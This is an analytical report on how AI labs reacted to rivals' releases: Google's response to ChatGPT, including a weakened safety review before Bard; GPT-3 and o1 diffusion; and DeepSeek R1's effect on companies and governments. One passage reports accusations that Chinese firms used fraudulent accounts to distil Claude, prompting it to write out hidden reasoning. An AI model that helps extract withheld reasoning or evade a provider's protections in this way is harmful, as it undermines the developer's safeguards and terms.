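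On 6 February Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and was at first open only to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023). An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The next month, employees questioned Pichai about his plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. Investors may have been reacting partly to Microsoft's new Bing, but Dean had been right that an error could hurt Google more than OpenAI.

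Google's first response, Bard, opened to the public in March. It used an existing model, so it depended less on new research than on permission to release a product.

Google then made larger changes. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Pichai said publicly that combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). DeepMind had a reputation inside the company for work without direct uses in Google's products. In December the merged group introduced Gemini, a new family of models that later replaced LaMDA's successors in Google's chatbot.

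### How much sooner did Google act?

Pichai has since suggested that ChatGPT made little difference to when Google launched Bard. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT. If Pichai meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, then ChatGPT hardly sped up Bard's launch at all.

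That estimate is probably too small. Pichai also said the chatbot still had many problems at the time, and that people would not have been "okay with Google putting out that product". Many of those problems remained when Google released it in March 2023. Without ChatGPT, the company would probably have spent longer trying to fix them. It seems reasonable to estimate that ChatGPT sped up the chatbot's release by several months, with a wide margin of error. Merging the research groups might have taken much longer without ChatGPT, since they had worked separately for nine years.

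The threat to search appeared more slowly than the "code red" implied. No witness at the main antitrust trial in autumn 2023 testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. By 2025 the evidence was mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots, but a Google executive said that AI summaries had increased American searches by 1.5% to 2%. Google may have avoided larger losses by responding early, so the later figures do not show that the alarm was mistaken.

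### Safety review before Bard

The January presentation included a fast-track review called "Green Lane", which pushed the groups checking AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would also "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Twitter obviously meant "increase".

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, provides the most detailed evidence. It drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers, most of them unnamed. According to employees, Google's leaders decided in December that the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that it might have to compromise. Products still had to score 100% on some measures,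 such as child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch.

Employees who tested Bard reported that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. In February one wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message. In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready, and she overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter.

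Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with extra safeguards and warnings. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

In reply, Gennai disputed who made the decision but confirmed that senior leaders received a list of risks and went ahead. The claim that managers told safety staff not to get in the way is weaker because it comes from unnamed employees. Weak oversight also had other causes besides ChatGPT. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were voluntary. Still, the meeting about lower scores took place within weeks of ChatGPT's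 launch, when the company was trying to release products faster. Google had begun to race by cutting safeguards before it had built a better model.

### Microsoft's worry in 2019

Three years earlier, Google's progress had alarmed Microsoft. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates. The exchange, titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in 2024 through the same antitrust case. In it, Scott admits that he had dismissed the AI programmes of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games. He became "very, very worried" when they used the computing systems they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

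Scott's example was BERT, a language model that Google published in October 2018. Google soon released the code and trained weights too. Microsoft therefore knew the full design and could have run Google's copy, but it took about six months to train its own version of the largest BERT model, which had 340 million weights and was tiny by later standards. Scott blamed Microsoft's infrastructure.

Scott estimated that Google already had BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, so Google had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Google had also just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of how well search engines answered questions. Scott thought Microsoft's core teams were too small and their ambitions had been too limited. Even with more resources, he wrote, they would need time to learn how to work at a larger scale.

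Microsoft took about as long to train its own version of BERT as David Baker's laboratory took to build RoseTTAFold from only an outline of DeepMind's method. Microsoft had far more money and a complete description of the model, but it lacked the systems and experience to train it quickly.

Trying to copy BERT also showed Scott that Microsoft was, by his estimate, "multiple years" behind Google. Nadella replied that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. According to The Decoder, "this" was probably the investment in OpenAI, which fits the email's title. Microsoft announced an initial investment of $1 billion less than six weeks later. Fortune (2024) likewise attributes the investment to fear that Google was years ahead.

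Scott was arguing for a deal, so he had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's weakness, and Nadella seems to have favoured the deal already. Much of the released email is blacked out. But Scott was writing privately to people who could check what he said, and his admission of the six-month delay is specific. The email is better evidence of a motivational effect than most executives' public statements.

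Microsoft's money and computers helped OpenAI develop the models behind ChatGPT. If fear of Google helped persuade Microsoft to invest, then Google's success with BERT indirectly helped create the product that alarmed Google three years later.

### OpenAI's own "code red"

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which scored well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and added it to its search engine the same day. Google's Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but its lead was shrinking.

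On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI would delay work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health care and shopping. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that Altman did not cancel these projects.

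According to Goldman, Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI had already tested the model when Altman wrote the memo, so the "code red" cannot have prompted the company to build it, though it may have helped with the final work or the release. The delays were also short, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

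OpenAI could learn from Gemini 3 that Google had caught up, but Google had not published its method. Altman responded by moving people and computing power from new sources of income to the main product. Reports of his memo don't mention any weakening of safety review, so on this evidence OpenAI's response was a milder form of racing than Google's three years earlier.

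## How much did GPT-3 and o1 speed up rival laboratories?

Two and a half years before ChatGPT alarmed Google, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. The paper explained much of the method, but OpenAI didn't release the weights, so rivals that wanted a similar model had to train their own. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, a model as good as GPT-3, and let researchers apply to download its weights.

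These dates come from Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, which cover GPT-3 and eight similar models. They show how long rivals took, but not how much time GPT-3 saved them. DeepMind might have trained Gopher in December 2020 even if OpenAI had published nothing. The 23-month gap also makes GPT-3 seem harder to copy than it was. Meta was the only developer that set out to copy it and succeeded, but most others built something larger or different, probably because an exact copy earns researchers little credit.

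### How early was GPT-3?

To estimate the time saved, Cottier first asked when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3. He combined three answers.

For one estimate, he extended several versions of the long-running growth trend in the computation developers used for training. On average, they reached GPT-3's scale in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. That date is a forecast for a typical model, but models that used ten times as much computation as the trend were fairly common. He therefore also calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's total, which was late July 2020, two months after the paper. A researcher who had trained large language models told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

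Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

(0.3 × 25) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.2 × 12) ≈ 11 months

Cottier's 90% interval runs from 5 to 17 months, which looks too narrow, since two of his three estimates lie outside it. He concedes that it should probably be wider, because the two estimates based on trends use the same data. One version of the trend also put the arrival of a model of GPT-3's scale as late as 2026. Leaving that version out would lower his overall estimate to about nine months. GPT-3 was probably early, but the evidence does not support a precise figure. Cottier thinks it came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than its rivals were.

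### From 11 months to six

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months by which GPT-3 arrived early and lowered the figure, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. Interest in language models had also been growing at the leading laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans.

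He could not tell what caused the speed-up. Rival researchers may have heard about GPT-3 privately, since news sometimes leaks between laboratories. He estimated that the model finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper. They may have learned from the paper or responded to the excitement that followed it.

OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid attention and published it on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their peak until 11 July. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after people with early access had posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working code. As with AlphaGo, specialists could read the method weeks before most people saw what the system could do.

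The surge in searches is weaker evidence about DeepMind and Google, whose researchers could learn about GPT-3 from its paper. Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that most accelerated the spread of models like GPT-3, but he is very uncertain whether it changed decisions at the leading laboratories. His definition of hype includes both attention and the belief that a result is worth pursuing, so it mixes motivational and informational effects.

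The best evidence about DeepMind comes from Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". GPT-3 therefore seems to have won more support for an existing project. This effect sounds mainly motivational, though managers may have supported the project because GPT-3 had convinced them that larger models would work. Irving did not make clear whether the push came from rumours about GPT-3, the paper or the publicity.

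### A reaction nobody could see

To outsiders, rival laboratories hardly seemed to react to GPT-3. A few months after the GPT-3 paper, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* whether any organisation would treat the model as a Sputnik moment. Gwern thought that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people but did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become more intelligent as they grow. Gwern challenged readers to name a single new model of the same basic type with even 17 billion weights, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

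DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, in November and December 2020 but did not publish the result for another 12 months. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a LessWrong post, points out that DeepMind had therefore secretly matched or surpassed GPT-3 in the year GPT-3 came out. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. Someone who looked only at public announcements would have seen no response until May 2021, when the South Korean company Naver announced a comparable model.

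Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that both of Google's laboratories were making scale a priority by May 2022. It also predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to offer their models directly to the public. Gwern later called this prediction the essay's most important mistake and applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to ChatGPT instead. GPT-3 had changed what the laboratories trained, but Google did not change its policy on releasing chatbots until ChatGPT.

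The rivals' doubts were partly technical, although Gwern said they lacked vision, which makes the problem sound like a matter of will. According to Gwern, DeepMind thought it would have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. Many researchers had also expected the gains from larger models to fade. GPT-3 was evidence against both views, so this part of its effect was informational.

### What o1 revealed

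On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. People had been asking models to "think step by step" for a couple of years, as the software developer Willison explains in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI went further by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train o1 to reason more effectively.

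OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 became more accurate with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 93% when OpenAI used a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts at each.

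Rivals could therefore learn that the approach worked, roughly how it worked, and that longer reasoning was worth the extra computation. David Baker's laboratory had learned about as much from DeepMind's talk on AlphaFold 2. OpenAI did not disclose its training algorithm or data, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Three Chinese companies soon released reasoning models of their own: DeepSeek, the internet company Alibaba, and Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing.

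| Date | Developer | Model | Time after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Moonshot | k0-math | 9 weeks |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 4 months |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 4 months |

The November models were previews or specialised in mathematics. In January DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed about as well as o1, and it published the method it had used to train R1.

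### Preparation, a hint or copying

DeepSeek was working on the necessary methods before o1. In February 2024 it published DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, along with the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Alibaba released its own mathematics models that August. Both companies evidently had the skills, but their earlier work does not show that they would have released reasoning models that autumn without o1.

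The companies may also have taken a hint from OpenAI. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. The three November releases came within 12 days of each other, which suggests that something prompted them, though the companies may simply have been racing one another. Ten weeks was probably enough time to act on a hint. Meta took 78 days to build OPT-175B, including training it from scratch, and a laboratory imitating o1 could start from a language model it already had.

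In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but it did not publish the evidence. In material accompanying a *Nature* paper that September, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It said it had trained the underlying language model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may therefore have learned from OpenAI indirectly, even if its denial is accurate.

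Distillation is a poor explanation for how rivals reproduced o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid the reasoning steps and rivals could collect only final answers and summaries. Distillation works well when the steps are visible. DeepSeek improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained R1's reasoning.

Preparation and a hint from o1 seem to best explain how DeepSeek got its model to reason. DeepSeek already had an algorithm and a strong language model, and o1 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth a serious effort. Copying may have contributed more to the general quality of the underlying language model than to its reasoning. This is an outside judgement, because none of the companies has published its plans from the summer of 2024.

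Evidence of distillation has since become stronger. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is one way to get around a hidden chain of thought.

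Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. Anthropic can see activity on its own service, but outsiders cannot check how it identified the companies. It also used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The accusations concern Claude rather than o1, so they do not show how DeepSeek built its first reasoning models.

### What a four-month lag can hide

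In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. That lag does not necessarily mean that rivals need only four months to copy whatever they see.

The lag between a launch and a rival's match does not show how much time the launch saved the rival. Suppose the battery firm Alder launches a new cell in January and its rival Birch launches an equally good one in May. Birch may have worked on the same chemistry for years and already planned a May launch, in which case Alder's launch saved it no time. Or Birch may have learned from the launch which chemistry worked and saved a year of research. Or it may have bought Alder's cell and taken it apart. The lag is four months in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what Birch knew and planned in December.

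Release dates can also mislead. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing, and OpenAI had GPT-3 for about seven months. If the leading laboratories still hold back finished models, open models are further behind than a comparison of releases suggests. Some open models also come from leading laboratories rather than followers, such as the two that OpenAI released in August 2025.

Training becomes cheaper over time, so a rival can catch up with an old model without learning anything from the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 could be matched in accuracy for $5 by 2021. Better chips and algorithms let more developers reach a given level of capability, but they also let the richest developers reach a higher one, so the leaders can stay ahead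 even as older capabilities spread.

In their model, Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer benefits equally from these improvements and that budgets stay constant. A leader that keeps its methods secret or raises its budget could pull further ahead. The gap could shrink if extra computing stopped making models much more useful, because leaders would then improve little while followers caught up.

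### Who could afford the computing

Computing power was the main obstacle for developers who wanted to follow GPT-3, according to Rethink Priorities. Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost $12 million in computing and the whole project, including trial runs, cost $49 million. For Meta's OPT-175B two years later, he estimates $1.7 million and $6 million. Much of the fall came from better chips, and Meta also benefited from published methods and free software. The average project still spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries.

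EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips, so it released a model with 20 billion weights instead. Cottier estimates that having OpenAI's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and EleutherAI, which was less experienced, about two months. But EleutherAI would still have needed more chips. Outside sponsors sometimes provided computing, as when French public agencies paid for €3 million of it to train BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. Governments otherwise took little part.

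Even with distillation, a rival needs chips to train on the millions of answers it has collected. Reasoning models also need more computing power after training, because they gain accuracy by thinking longer about each question. A laboratory with few chips might match o1 on an exam of 15 problems but be unable to give millions of users the same amount of thinking time.

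## What did DeepSeek's 2025 release change among its rivals?

DeepSeek published its low training cost a month before investors reacted to it. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a language model, with a paper that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17% on 27 January. Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss ever for an American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

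### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the run took about eight weeks.

The paper warns that this figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips, and the additional cost of training R1, which DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025 and put at $294,000. Mok points out in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the 10,000 older Nvidia chips DeepSeek reportedly bought would alone have cost close to $80 million. He also cites unnamed experts who told Reuters that the full investment could have exceeded $1 billion.

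The figure is believable for one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that a model of V3's size would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. This confirms only that the figure fits the model DeepSeek described, since outsiders cannot see how many runs came before.

V3 was cheap, but less so than the headlines suggested. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, told a House science subcommittee that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. Fist (2025) also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. That trend alone would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5 over eight months, so V3 cost about a quarter of what the trend would suggest, if the outside estimates of American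 costs are right.

### From the paper to the crash

The delay works as a rough natural experiment. Nvidia's shares were slightly higher on 24 January than on the day DeepSeek released V3, whereas they should have fallen around the New Year if the low cost had been enough to alarm investors. The V3 paper had caused as little alarm as InstructGPT did before ChatGPT.

R1 did not cause an immediate fall either. Its app attracted more attention. Over the weekend before the crash, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American App Store, as International Business Times' *Trump Says DeepSeek AI Should Be 'Wake Up Call'* reports. People who would never read a technical paper could now compare it with ChatGPT on their phones.

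The experiment is imperfect because R1 also provided new technical evidence. DeepSeek showed in December that it could train an ordinary language model cheaply, and in January that it could also match a leading reasoning model. Many investors probably first heard about V3's cost that weekend, when journalists and analysts explained it, so the information was new to them. Still, it had been public for a month, and it took a popular app to draw their attention to it.

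Investors were betting on what DeepSeek's rivals would do. Many expected the informational effect of the release to reduce spending, because American companies would buy fewer chips once they knew how to manage with fewer. Others expected spending to rise because of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource once it can be used more efficiently that total consumption rises. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, according to Mok, but took until the summer to recover fully.

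### What R1 gave away

OpenAI had disclosed only the outline of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how to train a model to reason by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a math problem or a program that must pass a set of tests.

The method is fairly simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, typically 16. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the high-scoring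 answers more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek first tried this on V3 without showing it any examples of human reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the Olympiad qualifying exam that OpenAI had used to test o1, according to the revised paper. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work. It also mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 with extra training stages, starting with a few thousand readable examples.

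A rival could learn from this that the simple approach worked and that a complicated system for judging each reasoning step was unnecessary. In terms of the four-route example, DeepSeek had revealed the route and mapped most of it. But it withheld its training data and many of the settings (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*).

DeepSeek also released R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use, change and sell the model. Rivals could therefore copy the technology itself, which the Soviet Union could not have done by watching a bomb explode. DeepSeek could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them.

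Within days, the search company Perplexity was running R1 on servers in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft was offering it to business customers. Running R1 cost money, since a model with 671 billion weights requires several expensive chips. DeepSeek also released smaller models, which were cheaper to run.

### Reproducing R1 for $30

Outside researchers quickly began to test the method. By 24 January, four days after R1's release, Pan, Zhang and colleagues had published *TinyZero* (2025), a small reproduction of R1-Zero. The group, led by a doctoral student at Berkeley, trained a model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the computing cost less than $30.

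TinyZero showed that the basic method worked outside DeepSeek. The $30 covered only training on one narrow game, Countdown, starting from a model that Alibaba had already paid to train. That figure is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory would pay to build a reasoning model from scratch.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started *Open R1* to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had withheld so that anyone could reproduce the whole process. The company collected 220,000 mathematics problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. Training on a subset of 94,000 problems produced better models than training on the full set, perhaps because the other problems were too easy.

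Zhang and colleagues found that several teams had roughly matched one of DeepSeek's smaller models within about 100 days of its release. DeepSeek's model, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the Olympiad qualifying exam, and two reproductions of the same size scored 72.7% and 73.0%. Another team got good results by training on only 817 carefully chosen examples.

None of these projects reproduced the full-sized R1 from scratch. Most of the teams trained their models on reasoning generated by R1. They learned to copy R1's behaviour, which is easier than learning to create it, and they could do so only because DeepSeek had released the weights and left the reasoning visible. Zhang and colleagues warn that several popular training sets contained questions from a standard mathematics test, so the teams' scores may be a little too high.

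R1's effect on universities and small companies was large and mostly informational. The leading American laboratories had less to learn from it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote publicly on 28 January that DeepSeek had independently found some of the main ideas behind o1. Chen had a reason to stress that OpenAI found them first, but the claim was true.

### Washington's response

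On the day of the crash, President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries", but also a positive development, because American companies might now be able to spend less for the same result. Meyer (2025) thought the administration had been blindsided, but Mok describes the political response as "rather subdued" compared with the stock market's.

Most of what the government did next had begun earlier.

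| Response in 2025 | What existed before R1's release |
|---|---|
| Trump's call to compete, 27 January | The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, announced on 21 January after months of private planning |
| Bans on government devices, from January | A 2022 law against TikTok on federal devices |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April | Chip controls since 2022, and talks about the H20 under President Biden |
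| AI Action Plan, July | Trump's promise to replace Biden's AI policy; he ordered the plan on 23 January |

Device bans were the quickest response. The House of Representatives told its offices not to use DeepSeek for official work, and Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January. These bans came from worries about censorship and user data stored in China. They limited the use of a rival's product, so they were not a way to learn from DeepSeek or race against it.

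Chip controls are a better test of urgency. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls and the US government restricted in October 2023. By January 2025, Nvidia was selling China the weaker H20. Days after the crash, the leaders of the House committee on China cited DeepSeek in a letter asking the administration to consider restricting the H20 too. The government restricted it in April. DeepSeek probably brought the decision forward, since officials had been discussing it for months without acting. But in July the government agreed to let sales resume, which suggests that the alarm did not last.

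Trump ordered the AI Action Plan three days after R1's release and four days before the crash, so the public panic cannot explain the order. DeepSeek may have influenced the plan's contents, which encouraged American open-weight models and called for evaluating Chinese ones for censorship. But the Commerce Department had already opposed restricting open weights in July 2024.

Members of Congress used the release much as Kingdon's theory predicts. At the subcommittee's hearing on DeepSeek in April, Lofgren (2025), the science committee's senior Democrat, said "Today the threat is plain as day for all to see" and reminded her colleagues that the committee had written several bipartisan AI bills in the previous Congress. But no large new programme followed. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year after Sputnik, whereas in May 2025 the White House proposed cutting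 it by more than half while protecting AI research.

### Earlier releases and larger budgets

American companies had more reason than the government to act quickly. On the day of the crash, Sam Altman said OpenAI would move up some of its releases. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained its models (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*).

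Altman's promise is hard to confirm. OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January, but that was on schedule. The company had previewed the model in December and invited outside safety testers to apply, and on 17 January Altman had said it would come out in a couple of weeks.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what OpenAI shared. On 6 February the company began showing users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning, after hiding most of o1's. Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights. In August it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. There is no sign that it had firm plans to do this before R1, so the release may be DeepSeek's most important effect on a leading American laboratory.

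The dates of Microsoft's and Meta's announcements do not support the claim, made by some, that DeepSeek caused a rise in AI spending. Microsoft said on 3 January, before R1's release, that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. Meta announced a budget of up to $65 billion on 24 January, four days after the release and before the crash, but companies do not usually plan that much spending in four days.

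The *Financial Times* put capital investment by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $151 billion in 2023, $246 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Spending grew by 63% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. If it had grown by 63% again, the 2025 total would have been $401 billion, and the difference of about $9 billion is too small to attribute to any cause.

Two years are too few to establish a trend, though, and growth that fast might have slowed without DeepSeek. In February 2025 the four companies planned to spend only about $320 billion in total, and they raised their plans later in the year. They attributed the increases mostly to customers wanting more computing than the companies could supply. DeepSeek may have pushed spending down by making models cheaper and up by making executives nervous, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The figures do rule out a large net effect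 in either direction.

### DeepSeek's Chinese rivals

In 2024, DeepSeek priced an earlier model, V2, so low that it started a price war with its Chinese competitors Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese companies therefore knew well before American investors did that DeepSeek could build good models cheaply.

R1 still surprised them, and some responded by using it. In February 2025 Tencent added R1 to its chatbot and began testing it in WeChat, China's main messaging app, while Baidu added it to its search engine. Both companies had spent years building models of their own. When a model's weights are open, rivals can adopt it before they try to match it.

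**Alibaba** made the largest financial commitment. On 24 February it said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. This was not necessarily a response to DeepSeek, because Alibaba was already investing at about that rate before R1 came out. Its capital investment in the last quarter of 2024 was about 32 billion yuan, which would come to 384 billion yuan over three years. Alibaba had also been releasing open models since 2023, so it did not need DeepSeek to show it the advantages of doing so.

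**Baidu** changed more. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models were better and would stay ahead. On 14 February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its next main model, and it did so on 30 June. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) counts no Baidu releases on its site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Li came close to saying that DeepSeek had changed his mind when he told investors that Baidu had learned from it that opening the best models helps them spread. That lesson was about the market rather than how to build a model, so the effect was motivational under the narrow definition.

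**Moonshot** released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it was only slightly weaker. But Clark noted in *Import AI 398* that Moonshot did not release the weights and said much less about how it had trained the model. Almost all the attention went to DeepSeek. Moonshot then reportedly cut its advertising, and in July it released Kimi K2 with open weights. K2's architecture was very similar to that of DeepSeek's V3 and included DeepSeek's method of saving memory. Moonshot learned something technical by adopting this design, so it is one of the better examples of a rival that changed both its methods and its strategy.

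Hugging Face describes a wider change of mood among Chinese companies, from asking whether they could build advanced models to asking how to build them well. If they had doubted that anyone could do it with the chips available in China, R1 removed that technical doubt. But Hugging Face makes its money from open models and has an interest in calling R1 a turning point. Its figures, which show ByteDance and Tencent releasing eight to nine times as many models as before, are more convincing than its account of the mood.

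### Beijing joins in

CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* suggests that the Chinese government probably orchestrated the release of R1 and several other Chinese models before the Lunar New Year. The only evidence it gives is the timing, but companies everywhere try to finish work before a long holiday. Mok thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise. The company had grown out of a hedge fund and paid for its own chips.

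Officials quickly took an interest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 came out, so he must have been invited before R1 was widely known. On 17 February, he and other business leaders met President Xi Jinping. Local governments soon began using DeepSeek's models in public services.

The Chinese government's AI policy and funding predated R1. The government announced "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, in March 2024, and state investors set up a 60-billion-yuan AI fund three days before R1's release. DeepSeek gave officials a national success to celebrate and perhaps made them friendlier to private technology companies, but there is little sign that it changed their plans. Chinese leaders had less cause for alarm than American ones because DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

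### Was it a Sputnik moment?

On 26 January the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the phrase spread widely within a day. Others shared his alarm, including Thierer (2025), a policy analyst who testified beside Fist in April and headed the first part of his statement "China Has Caught Up". Their best evidence was that R1 came out unexpectedly soon, four months after o1. American policy had been based on the assumption that export controls would keep Chinese laboratories well behind.

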